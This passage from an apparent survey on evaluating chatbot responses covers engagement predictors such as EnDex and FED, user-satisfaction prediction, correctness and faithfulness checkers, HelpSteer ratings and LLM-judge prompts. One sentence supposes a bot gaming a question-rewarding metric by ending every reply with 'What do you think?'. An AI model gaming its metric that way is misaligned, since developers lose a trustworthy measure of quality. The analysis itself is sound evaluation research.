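| 300 written by people | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| All 600 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

Adding engagement raised the correlation on the full set from 0.55 to 0.64 (0.54 to 0.61 by Pearson), but the results differed between model and human responses. Most of the model's responses were off topic, so relevance largely determined their quality, and adding engagement lowered the Pearson correlation for them from 0.55 to 0.48. Nearly all the human responses were relevant, so people judged them on other qualities, and engagement alone did better than the average. This suggests that engagement becomes more useful as systems improve.

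Later tests were less encouraging. *EnDex* (2022) retested the classifier on the same 600 responses and found a Spearman correlation with human ratings of −0.13 before the training on DailyDialog and 0.45 after it. The direct labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the copied ones on those responses. On FED's engagement ratings, however, the extra training lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.20.

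Yeh and colleagues correlated the engagement score with overall quality. The correlation was 0.41 on Ghazarian and colleagues' own data and 0.31 on Topical-Chat, but between −0.14 and 0.16 for single responses or conversations in the other datasets. These low correlations show that the engagement score can't replace an overall score. The classifier may still have judged engagement correctly, because an engaging response isn't necessarily a good one.

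### Learning from reactions on Reddit

EnDex gets its labels from readers' behaviour. It scores Reddit posts on four signs of engagement: positive emotion in the replies, the amount of detail in them, upvotes minus downvotes, and the number of replies. It adjusts the votes and reply counts for the thread's popularity, because a dull post on a busy thread can get more of both than a good post on a quiet one.

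They also limited the influence of very popular posts by converting each count x to x/(x + α), where α is the median count. For replies α is 1, so one reply gives 0.5 and a hundred replies give 0.99. They then discarded posts with middling scores, which left about 40,000 engaging and 40,000 unengaging posts. They trained a RoBERTa classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Averaged over ten training runs, EnDex had a Spearman correlation with people's ratings of engagement of 0.38 on Reddit posts and 0.40 on conversations between people. On FED's ratings it reached only 0.23, while a rule that checked whether the response asked a question reached 0.32.

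*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that users tend to write richer messages after an assistant asks a question that shows curiosity. Such questions may help, but users who are already interested may simply prompt more of them. A rule that rewards questions would also be very easy to game, since a bot could end every response with "What do you think?" In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the assistants that most often ended their responses with a routine offer to continue also had more conversations end early (a correlation of 0.83 across the seven assistants), though this may partly reflect how the simulated users decided when to stop.

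### The FED metric

Mehri and Eskenazi used DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, as a stand-in for the user. Their FED metric measures how likely DialoGPT is to answer a response with "Wow! Very interesting" and how likely it is to answer with "That's really boring".

For each dimension in their scheme, they wrote between zero and four positive follow-ups and between one and four negative ones. The score is

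score = Σᵢ D(c + r, pᵢ) − Σⱼ D(c + r, nⱼ),

where c is the conversation so far, r is the response, each pᵢ is a positive follow-up and each nⱼ a negative one. D is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT gives to the follow-up. For dimensions of the whole conversation, the formula leaves out r.

This example uses one follow-up of each kind and invented probabilities. After "Older eggs are easier to peel", DialoGPT gives "Wow! Very interesting" a probability of 0.0004 and "That's really boring" 0.0001, so the score is ln 0.0004 − ln 0.0001, or 1.39. After "It depends", the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.0002, so the score is −0.69. Both follow-ups are unlikely in either case, but the score depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

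This no longer holds for a dimension without positive follow-ups. Its score depends only on how unlikely the complaints are, so a bizarre response that makes every stock remark unlikely could score well.

The next table gives the Spearman correlations with people's average ratings. Mehri and Eskenazi tried four versions of DialoGPT, which had either 345 or 762 million parameters and were either fine-tuned from the language model GPT-2 or trained from scratch.

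| Dimension | 762M, fine-tuned | Range of the other three versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Single responses** | | |
| Interesting | 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Engaging | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Specific | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Fluent | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Relevant | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Correct | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Understandable | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
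| Overall | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| **Whole conversations** | | |
| Topic depth | 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Diverse | 0.42 | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| Understanding | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Flexible | 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| Informative | 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Likeable | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Coherent | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Error recovery | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Inquisitive | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
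| Consistent | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Overall | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.40 |

Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the differences to DialoGPT's training data, which came from Reddit. People on Reddit often say whether a post is fascinating or dull. Nearly all posts are understandable, so the data had few examples of people reacting to one they couldn't understand. Reddit threads also involve many people, and a reader is unlikely to object when someone contradicts an earlier comment.

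This explanation fits the results, but others are possible. People found nearly all the FED responses understandable, which would keep the correlation with understandability low for any predictor. The researchers also used ten of the conversations and the 762M fine-tuned model to adjust the follow-ups slightly. That may be why only this version shows any relation to relevance or correctness, while all four do about equally well on interest.

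FED's result for engaging responses, 0.32, is no better than the question-detecting rule's. Its result for interest, 0.41, is more impressive for a method that needs no ratings, but at that level FED still picks the more interesting of two responses only about 63% of the time.

### FED on other conversations

FED's overall score predicted quality poorly on other data. Yeh and colleagues found a Spearman correlation with overall quality of −0.14 on Topical-Chat, 0.00 on PersonaChat and −0.08 on replies from Twitter. Even on FED's own responses they got 0.10, about half the published figure. The main exception was a set of DailyDialog responses that people had rated for coherence, where the correlation reached 0.51. *IM2* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) cites FED's poor results outside its own data as a reason to combine several metrics.

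*A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (2023) examines FED's separate scores on conversations with Athena, an Alexa Prize bot. The scores for interesting, engaging and specific were positively correlated with one another, but had a strong negative correlation with the scores for appropriate, understandable and fluent. An average over all the dimensions could therefore hide a good score for interest. By contrast, when people rated the FED responses, the chatbot Meena came first or tied for first on all six dimensions.

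The paper suggests two causes: Athena's conversations are very unlike those on Reddit, and many of the follow-ups for related dimensions are nearly identical. FED's scores were of little use for choosing between Athena's possible responses.

FED may work better with only the negative follow-ups. *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that FED scores based on these alone had some correlation with human ratings of 11 systems. Mehri and Eskenazi had expected negative follow-ups to be more informative, since people complain about irrelevant responses but rarely praise relevant ones.

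### Reading the user's next message

FED uses hypothetical user reactions, but logged conversations often include the user's real reaction. Researchers can now give that reaction to a language model and ask whether the user was satisfied.

Automatic scores of user satisfaction can agree well with human readers' judgments. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored users' satisfaction with responses in coding conversations from 1 to 5, and manual reviews matched its scores in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers, like the model, had to infer satisfaction from signs such as thanks and complaints, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model or the reviewers correctly judged how satisfied users were.

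Users' own reports are much harder to predict. *Beyond Fluent Responses* describes tests on 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations. The user had marked the preceding response as dissatisfying for 17.8% of the messages. The measure was average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying response, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score 17.8%.

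| Predictor | User's message only | With the response before it | With the user's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Small BERT model | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| Best anomaly detector | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse when it could see the response, apparently because it mistook ordinary changes of subject for signs of dissatisfaction. The small BERT model did better, but messages from the same conversation could be in both its training and test data, which may have helped it. The anomaly detector, which looks for unusual messages, improved greatly when it could compare a message with the user's previous one. In one case, a user had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". The word alone is ambiguous, but the abrupt change of style suggests impatience.

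*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describes a way to make predictions of user satisfaction more accurate and easier to check. A language model writes descriptions of satisfied and dissatisfied behaviour, such as "User says 'Thank you'", and the system predicts satisfaction from how well each description fits the conversation. It mostly did better than earlier methods, and the results suggest that prompting a language model directly may not be accurate enough. However, the system may still mistake politeness for satisfaction. In one example it counts as satisfied, the assistant says the requested dates are unavailable, and the user declines an alternative and says thank you.

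### How far knowing the user helps

Engagement also depends on the user. One person may enjoy a long answer that another finds tedious, so a predictor with no information about the user can only estimate what the average user would like.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested whether a user's past ratings help predict their other ratings. In the conversations they used, Chinese speakers planned meals, gifts, trips or a course of learning with an AI assistant and rated every response from 1 to 5. For each user, the language model Qwen3-8B compared responses that the user had rated differently and wrote notes on what made a response acceptable or excellent to that person. It then used the notes to predict the user's ratings on a different kind of task. The test covered 6,474 responses and 90 users.

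| Predictor | Spearman correlation | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a few general examples | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Language model with a general rubric for satisfaction | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| The user's rating of the most similar past response | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Language model with notes on the user, adjusted to the user's past scores | 0.37 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns that the predictor found with the share of its flags that were right. About 16% of ratings in the whole collection were 3 or lower, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.27. The general judges were barely better at finding dissatisfied users than flagging every response, and the judge with notes was modestly better.

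Much of the gain in correlation may come from knowing how generously a user rates. Someone who gives nearly everything a 5 will probably give the next response a 5, and a predictor can exploit this without reading the response. This would explain why copying an old rating did almost as well as writing notes. A stronger model helped a little. On a subset of 20 users, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 with notes and adjusted scores, compared with 0.38 for Qwen3-8B.

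Predictors can also combine a user's profile with their reaction. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes a scorer for role-playing conversations that receives a description of one user's tastes and, in one version, that user's next message. The scorer assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 5 and uses these as weights to average the ratings, so an uncertain case can get a score such as 3.5.

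Choosing between two responses is a better test of whether a predictor captures a user's tastes, because even a generous rater has to prefer one. Hong and colleagues collected 800 such choices from the logs of a Chinese assistant. They gave their predictor a short profile of each user, covering age, region, education, stage of life, device type, AI use and feedback habits. They had trained it on cases where users asked for a new response, assuming that the later response was better.

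| Why the preferred response was better | Without profile | With profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's present state | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| It met an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| It suited the user's preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| It respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| All pairs | 76.9% | 81.9% | 82.7% |

The profile helped mainly with style. The same was true for 18 general-purpose language models, which chose correctly in only 55% to 65% of cases without a profile. The best of them, GLM-5.1, improved from 65% to 67% overall with a profile.

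The human annotators saw the conversations and the two responses but no profiles, and they did slightly better overall than the predictor with a profile. A careful reader must therefore be able to learn much of what a profile adds about style from the conversation itself. If so, a predictor that read the conversation better could do without some of the personal data, at least once the user has written enough to reveal a preference.

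## Predicting correctness

Reply B from the egg example, "About forty minutes at a full boil", is clear and sensible but false, and nothing in the conversation reveals the error. A predictor can judge understandability or sensibleness from the text alone, but detecting this error requires information about how long eggs take to boil, which the predictor must either already have or look up.

Correctness also covers four checks. Suppose the assistant has a recipe with a ten-minute cooking time and has already told the user to start the egg in cold water.

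| Check | What to compare the reply with | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Truth about the world | Anything known about eggs | "About forty minutes at a full boil" |
| Faithfulness to a source | The recipe | "The recipe says twelve minutes" |
| Consistency with earlier turns | The assistant's own advice | "As I said, start with boiling water" |
| Conversational correctness | The user's question | "An egg has about six grams of protein" |

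A reply can pass one check and fail another. If the recipe had a misprint that read "forty minutes", reply B would be faithful to the recipe but still false.

### Checking claims on the web

Most current methods check whether a reply is true by splitting it into short claims, searching for evidence on each one, and using a language model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Splitting is useful because a reply can be partly right. Reply A makes one claim about boiling time and another about cooling the egg, and each needs its own evidence.

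*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) explains a weakness of SAFE, a widely used checker of this kind. SAFE runs five searches for each claim but reads only the snippets the search engine returns, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table halfway down a page.

Their own checker reads the sources for replies to difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding. The assistant has to cite a source for every factual claim in these replies. Except on coding questions, a language model extracts the claims and their citations, then searches up to five times, stopping early if it has enough evidence. The program downloads the most promising web pages and PDFs and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A second step judges whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

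To test the checker, two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took around ten hours.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students' agreed labels | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |

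Reading whole documents probably helps, but this test is too small to show it. With about 120 claims, the margin of error on each percentage in the last column is five to seven points. The figures also aren't corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most of the claims were unsupported.

Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking whether it supports the claim, but it misses most errors. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 7.0% of its claims, while 29.5% weren't supported by the cited source. In one example, an assistant correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires their answers not to change over time.

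The checker measures whether claims have support, which is not quite the same as whether they are true. "Boil it for ten minutes" fails if the cookbook it cites doesn't exist, even if the advice is correct. A false claim without a citation could go undetected, because the extraction step looks for claims with citations.

Splitting can also remove the context needed to check a claim. Fan and colleagues don't split replies about code, because a search for a function defined in the reply would find nothing and the checker would wrongly mark it as invented. Instead, a model with web search checks the whole reply for nonexistent packages and functions.

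### Comparing a reply with its source

Faithfulness is easier to check than truth because the source to check against is already given. The older method is textual entailment, in which a classifier predicts whether a source implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the recipe "Boil a large egg for ten minutes" implies "It takes ten minutes", contradicts "It takes forty minutes", and leaves "Cool it in cold water" open.

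Entailment classifiers work best on plain statements, but people in conversation also give opinions, refer back to earlier remarks and admit that they don't know. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, designed a checker for this kind of text. It processes a conversation one turn at a time:

1. A language model lists every claim in the turn, using the earlier conversation to fill in what words like "it" refer to. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and one about the speaker.
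2. The model compares each claim with the source and with a list of claims saved from earlier turns, and marks it as verified or not.
3. It sorts the unverified claims into contradictions, claims without evidence, personal statements or opinions, and admissions of not knowing.
4. It saves the verified claims and the personal statements for use in later turns.

Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on four sets of conversations in which people had labeled whether turns were faithful to a source. They compared it with FActScore, an older method that checks claims without using the conversation, and with a single prompt to an LLM judge. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels when run with GPT-5.

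| Dataset | VISTA | FActScore | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| BEGIN | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| FaithDial | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| FADE | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% |

VISTA did better on all four, although the differences on AIS were too small to be significant. Both the conversation history and the worked examples in the prompts helped. With DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.2% without the history in step 1, and to 70.2% without the examples.

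The low scores on AIS and FADE may partly reflect poor labels. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 turns from the four datasets claim by claim, with high agreement (alpha = 0.83). They disagreed with the original label on 26.4% of the turns, so a checker that matched the students perfectly would have scored 73.6% against the original labels. In most of the disagreements, the students found something unsupported in a turn that the dataset had marked as faithful. They may have been more careful because they judged each claim separately, but they also had different instructions.

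VISTA with GPT-5 matched the students' labels on 92.5% of turns, but calling every turn unfaithful would have matched 83.3%. For single claims, it chose the right one of five labels 81.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for always answering "verified". The students found only eight contradicted claims among 888, so this test is weak evidence of how well VISTA detects contradictions.

A checker's small errors on individual claims add up over a turn. The turns averaged about four claims, and one unverified claim makes the whole turn count as unfaithful. If a checker passed 95% of supported claims and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 19% of turns with four supported claims.

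The rule also penalises ordinary chat, because the benchmarks count personal statements and opinions, such as naming a favourite painter, as unfaithful. These made up a quarter of the claims. For a chatbot, reporting them separately makes more sense, and VISTA's labels allow this. Admissions of not knowing should also have their own label, since they make no false claim. On a separate dataset of refusals and ordinary answers, VISTA labelled 90.6% of cases correctly.

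Tool results can serve as a source in the same way. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) compares an LLM judge with two experts on 50 conversations with tool-using assistants. The paper reports that all three agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the assistant had invented tool information, and in 82.7% on whether it had achieved the user's goal. Neither percentage is possible for three-way agreement on 50 conversations, but both fit the average agreement between pairs of raters. If they are pairwise averages and the labels were yes or no, all three agreed in 92% and 74% of cases. Either way, the raters agreed more often on whether tool information was invented than on whether the user's goal was achieved.

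### Contradictions between turns

Some contradictions are visible only in context. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. Taken separately, both claims could be true if the assistant had two brothers, but in the conversation it is clearly talking about the same one.

The contradiction detection test used 500 conversations, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

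| Model | VISTA, comparing claims | VISTA with the full conversation | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 81.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.6% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Comparing claims alone worked badly. GPT-5 found only 15% of the contradictions this way, but 86% when it also had the full conversation. The saved list of earlier claims still helped weaker models. Without it, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 66.4%, while GPT-5's fell by only one point. GPT-5 did best with a single prompt, so a strong model may not need the extra steps for this check.

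Even with a score of 89.4%, GPT-5 could raise many false alarms in practice, where contradictions are much rarer. With the single prompt, it found 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the other conversations. If 5% of a chatbot's turns contained a contradiction and these rates held, GPT-5 would find about 43 of the 50 contradictions in 1,000 turns and raise about 76 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. A developer could still use it to choose turns for people to read, but not to report how often the chatbot contradicts itself.

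A contradiction isn't always a fault either. An assistant that says "Sorry, I meant ten minutes, not forty" contradicts itself and is right to do so.

### Whether the reply does what the user asked

Conversational correctness is hard to predict from the wording alone, and FED's score for it correlated only 0.13 with people's ratings. The check can be more concrete for assistants with tools, because the user either gets the specific thing they wanted or doesn't.

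In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues had an LLM judge decide whether the assistant had fully met each request, based on the messages, the tool calls and their results. Its verdicts matched people's fairly well (kappa 0.68). The judge agreed with people less on the five graded aspects of quality, such as consistency and efficiency, where kappa was 0.53 even with partial credit for close scores.

An agent can be accurate without being useful. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same average score for correctness (0.861 and 0.866), but GPT-5.4-mini met 56.3% of requests and Opus met 69.6%. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of the nine agents and sometimes gave up, which an agent can do without saying anything false. Across the nine agents, the combined quality score had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23 with the share of requests met. The correlation for correctness alone,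 calculated from the published averages, was 0.60, so correctness is a better guide to success than the combined score, but it can't replace measuring success directly.

The judge is given only the tool results for the current request. If the assistant reuses the date of a basketball game that it found earlier, the judge may treat the date as invented. Gholami and colleagues don't know how often this changes a verdict, but it could partly explain why all nine agents had lower success rates on follow-up requests.

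An assistant can also reach the right result in the wrong way, such as by booking the right hotel without asking the user to confirm. In *DialFork* (2026), which includes tasks such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud, an LLM judge rated a conversation that followed the required procedure above one that departed from it 96% of the time. The departures were deliberate, and accidental ones may be harder to notice.

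### Correctness ratings in HelpSteer

The checkers above look for evidence. The alternative is to train a model to predict people's ratings of correctness. The best-known public ratings come from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which about 200 people rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* defines correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, so a response can lose points for leaving something out even if everything in it is true, and a reply of "It depends" would probably get a low score.

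For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21,362 responses from stronger models, with at least three raters for each. Agreement was poor at first, so they clarified the instructions, removed unreliable raters, kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and dropped responses on which raters still differed widely about helpfulness. In the process, they discarded about half of all the ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations with helpfulness, and agreement measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more.

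| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first, HelpSteer2 | Final agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Correctness and helpfulness scores were closely correlated in HelpSteer. Correctness alone explained 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, based on the squared correlation, and adding the remaining three attributes raised this to only 73.0%.

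Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were coherent, so they differed mainly in accuracy. This is plausible, but cleaner ratings would also raise the correlation. The same people also rated both qualities, so a halo effect may have contributed. When Müller and colleagues had outsiders rate conversations about films, accuracy scores correlated with scores for understanding, ease of use and usefulness, which suggests that raters inferred all of them from the same cues.

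The importance of correctness also depends on the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) counts the words people used to explain why they preferred one response to another. Words related to correctness, such as "accurate" and "missing", appeared in 62.4% of explanations for science and technology questions and 55.1% of those for code. But in open-ended chat, factual errors explained little of how people rated the conversation.

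Raters also seem to have judged correctness partly by comparison. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.01 between the correctness ratings of the two responses to each HelpSteer2 question, even though two responses to the same hard question should both tend to score low. In the original HelpSteer, where people rated each response independently, 29% of the variation in correctness was between questions. HelpSteer2's raters saw the two responses one after the other, which Wang and colleagues hoped would help them give a much better response a much higher score. It may also have led them to mark a response down because the other was better. This explanation is uncertain because the datasets also differ in other ways, including the questions and the models.

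### Predicting the ratings

In Wang and colleagues' predictor for HelpSteer2, a large language model processes the question and the response, and a final layer converts the model's internal representation of the response's last token into five numbers, one for each attribute. Training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and people's ratings. The larger of their two predictors chose the better of two responses 92.0% of the time on RewardBench, a set of test pairs. RewardBench tests overall preference, so this result doesn't show how well the model predicted correctness.

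*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) reports separate results for four attributes on the multi-turn conversations in HelpSteer2. Its method uses a model's internal representations rather than a written verdict. It makes two copies of a conversation, adds a high score to the end of one and a low score to the end of the other, and subtracts the model's representations of the two. A small regression, trained on human ratings, converts the difference into a score. The paper compares this method with two prompted models and with M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge text. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha between predicted and human scores.

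| Attribute | Qwen3-14B, prompted | Qwen3-Max, prompted | M-Prometheus | BoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Verbosity | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

BoRP predicted correctness better than the other methods did, but correctness was still its weakest attribute. Human raters agreed more about correctness than about the other three attributes, so disagreement among them can't be the main explanation for BoRP's low score. The score is probably low because length and difficulty are visible in the text, while recognizing an error requires knowing the facts. *Poolwise* puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater on correctness at 0.63. This suggests that BoRP, at 0.50, is less reliable than one more rater would be, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

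None of these predictors looks anything up, so a predictor may give a high score to a false response that sounds like the ones people rated highly. When raters miss an error, their ratings also train the predictor to accept it. Wang and colleagues removed most questions about code from HelpSteer2 because their raters weren't programmers.

### Staying close to the source or to the conversation

A system can get a perfect faithfulness score by copying its source. If the user says "I'm scared of overcooking it" and the assistant pastes in the recipe, the source supports every word of the reply, but the reply ignores the user's worry.

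*Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) studies this conflict between attribution and specificity. Attribution means that the source supports the reply. Specificity here means how well the reply fits what the other person has just said, rather than how detailed it is. The paper measures attribution with an entailment classifier and specificity by how likely the dialogue model DialoGPT is to produce the reply after the conversation.

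Researchers trained a small language model, T5, on conversations in which one person draws on Wikipedia, then deleted some of the words in its input. Deleting parts of the conversation raised attribution and lowered specificity, while deleting parts of the source did the opposite. Neither change made the system better, so a system can score higher on either measure just by ignoring one of its two inputs.

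They then compared several systems. The table shows the automatic scores, scaled so that copying the source gets 1 for attribution and 0 for specificity, and DialoGPT's own reply, written without the source, gets 0 for attribution and 1 for specificity. People rated 100 examples, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Replies from | Attribution, automatic | Specificity, automatic | Attribution, people | Specificity, people |
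|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| T5 trained to favour attribution | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| The person in the original conversation | 0.19 | 0.30 | | |

The trade-off is large in the automatic scores but small in people's ratings. The version trained to favour attribution gained 0.22 on the automatic measure but only 0.03 in people's ratings, which is within the margin of error. The human replies in the original conversations scored lower on automatic attribution than either system's replies. Chawla and colleagues think the automatic measures miss the richer and more varied sentences that people write. Some of the human replies probably also contained opinions and personal remarks, which no source could support.

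Optimising the scores made the problem worse. Chawla and colleagues had the system plan the features of each reply before writing it, and used a second model to edit the plans to improve the automatic scores. For one type of plan, editing raised automatic attribution from 0.54 to 0.80, but people's combined rating of attribution and specificity stayed at 0.79. The edited replies tended to be shorter and blander. One reply about the length of iguanas lost its opening, "i'm not sure, but i do know that", and became a flat statement. DialoGPT assigns high probability to short, bland replies, which raises their specificity scores.

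The systems are old and the replies were short, but the conflict probably still matters for assistants that answer from documents. Earlier research cited in the paper found similar trade-offs between attribution and engagement, fluency and diversity. A team that measures faithfulness should also measure whether the reply responds to the user, and have people check both when it changes the system to improve a score.

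### What search, tools and reference answers add

How well a judge can check correctness depends mainly on the evidence it has.

| What the judge has | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | Contradictions, relevance, well-known facts | Recent, obscure or private facts |
| A source or tool results | Whether they support the reply | Errors in the source |
| Web search | Most public facts | Facts that few pages cover |
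| Code execution | Calculations and whether code runs | Whether it was the right calculation |
| A reference answer | Whether the reply agrees with it | Other good answers |

Without search, a judge relies on what it learned in training. It would probably catch the error that an egg takes forty minutes to cook, because many recipes give the right time. Errors about obscure facts are harder to catch. When Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, the models often guessed about real works, but were more likely to decline to answer about works that didn't exist. An LLM judge may likewise accept a wrong detail about a real paper because it learned a little about the paper in training.

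*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a system that first decides which tools would help for judging a reply. It can check facts with a web search and check code or mathematics by running a program. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary LLM judge. This avoids needless searches on replies such as "Good luck with the egg!", but the system can miss an error if it doesn't recognise that a reply contains something to check.

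A reference answer makes checking easier, since the judge only has to compare two texts. It works well for questions with one short answer. For open questions it can have the same problem as word overlap, since a strict judge given a reference of ten minutes would reject "Twelve should do". A list of facts that any good answer must include, or a range such as nine to twelve minutes, would avoid this, but someone has to write one for every question. This is practical for a fixed test set but not possible for live conversations, where the judge has to find its own evidence.

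## Scoring each dimension with a language model as judge

Developers can prompt a language model to judge any dimension they can describe in words, such as correctness, sensibleness or empathy. Unlike the small predictors, an LLM judge needs no training examples, and developers can change a dimension just by rewriting a sentence. But in studies from 2025 and 2026, the correlations between LLM judges' scores and human ratings range from below zero to almost 0.9.

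### Writing the prompt

A typical prompt contains a definition of the dimension, a description of each score level, the conversation, and instructions for the answer. This invented example is for sensibleness:

> Sensibleness is whether a response makes sense as a reply to what came before it. Do not consider whether the response is true, detailed or interesting.
>
> - 1: The response makes no sense as a reply, or nobody could understand it.
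> - 2: The response makes some sense, but its connection to the conversation is unclear.
> - 3: The response makes complete sense as a reply.
>
> A user asked how long to hard-boil an egg. The system responded, "It depends".
>
> Explain your judgement in one sentence, then give a score from 1 to 3.

For the other four egg replies, only the quoted response changes. The table gives the scores that follow from the definition and some mistakes a judge could make. None of these are measured results.

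| Reply | Score by the definition | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" | 3 | |
| B "About forty minutes at a full boil" | 3 | A lower score because the reply is false |
| C "It depends" | 3 | A lower score because the reply is unhelpful |
| D "My sister plays the cello" | 1 | |
| E "Minutes egg the ten boil about" | 1 | A higher score because the right words are there |

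The prompt's second sentence is meant to prevent the mistakes on B and C. Without it, a judge could reasonably count truth or helpfulness as part of making sense.

Language models write from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes before the score. An explanation written afterward may just justify the score already given.

The simplest way to get the score is to read it from the model's answer. The alternative is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 for "It depends" are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, the weighted average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.60 × 3, or 2.55. For reply A, probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95 give 2.94. The model would probably write 3 for both.

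Weighted scores avoid ties, which helps when ranking many similar responses, but the finer differences may reflect a dimension other than the one being scored. For example, the probabilities for the reply "It depends" may be more spread out because the reply is vague, which is a matter of specificity. Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and a model that has already written out its reasoning tends to put nearly all the probability on one score. Running the prompt several times and averaging the scores is a slower substitute.

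Developers also have to decide how much of a long conversation to show the judge. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, tried whole conversations, summaries, and excerpts from the beginning, the end or both. They were competing in DSTC12, the contest to predict students' ratings of chatbots. On their validation data, the choice among these inputs affected the correlations slightly more than the choice among three language models. They also tried adding scored examples to the prompt, but for eight of the ten dimensions their best prompt had only a definition.

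Some of these combinations probably came out best by chance. The best one for non-repetition used only the first 40% of the conversation, so the judge couldn't detect repetition in the rest.

### ChatGPT on the ABC-Eval behaviours

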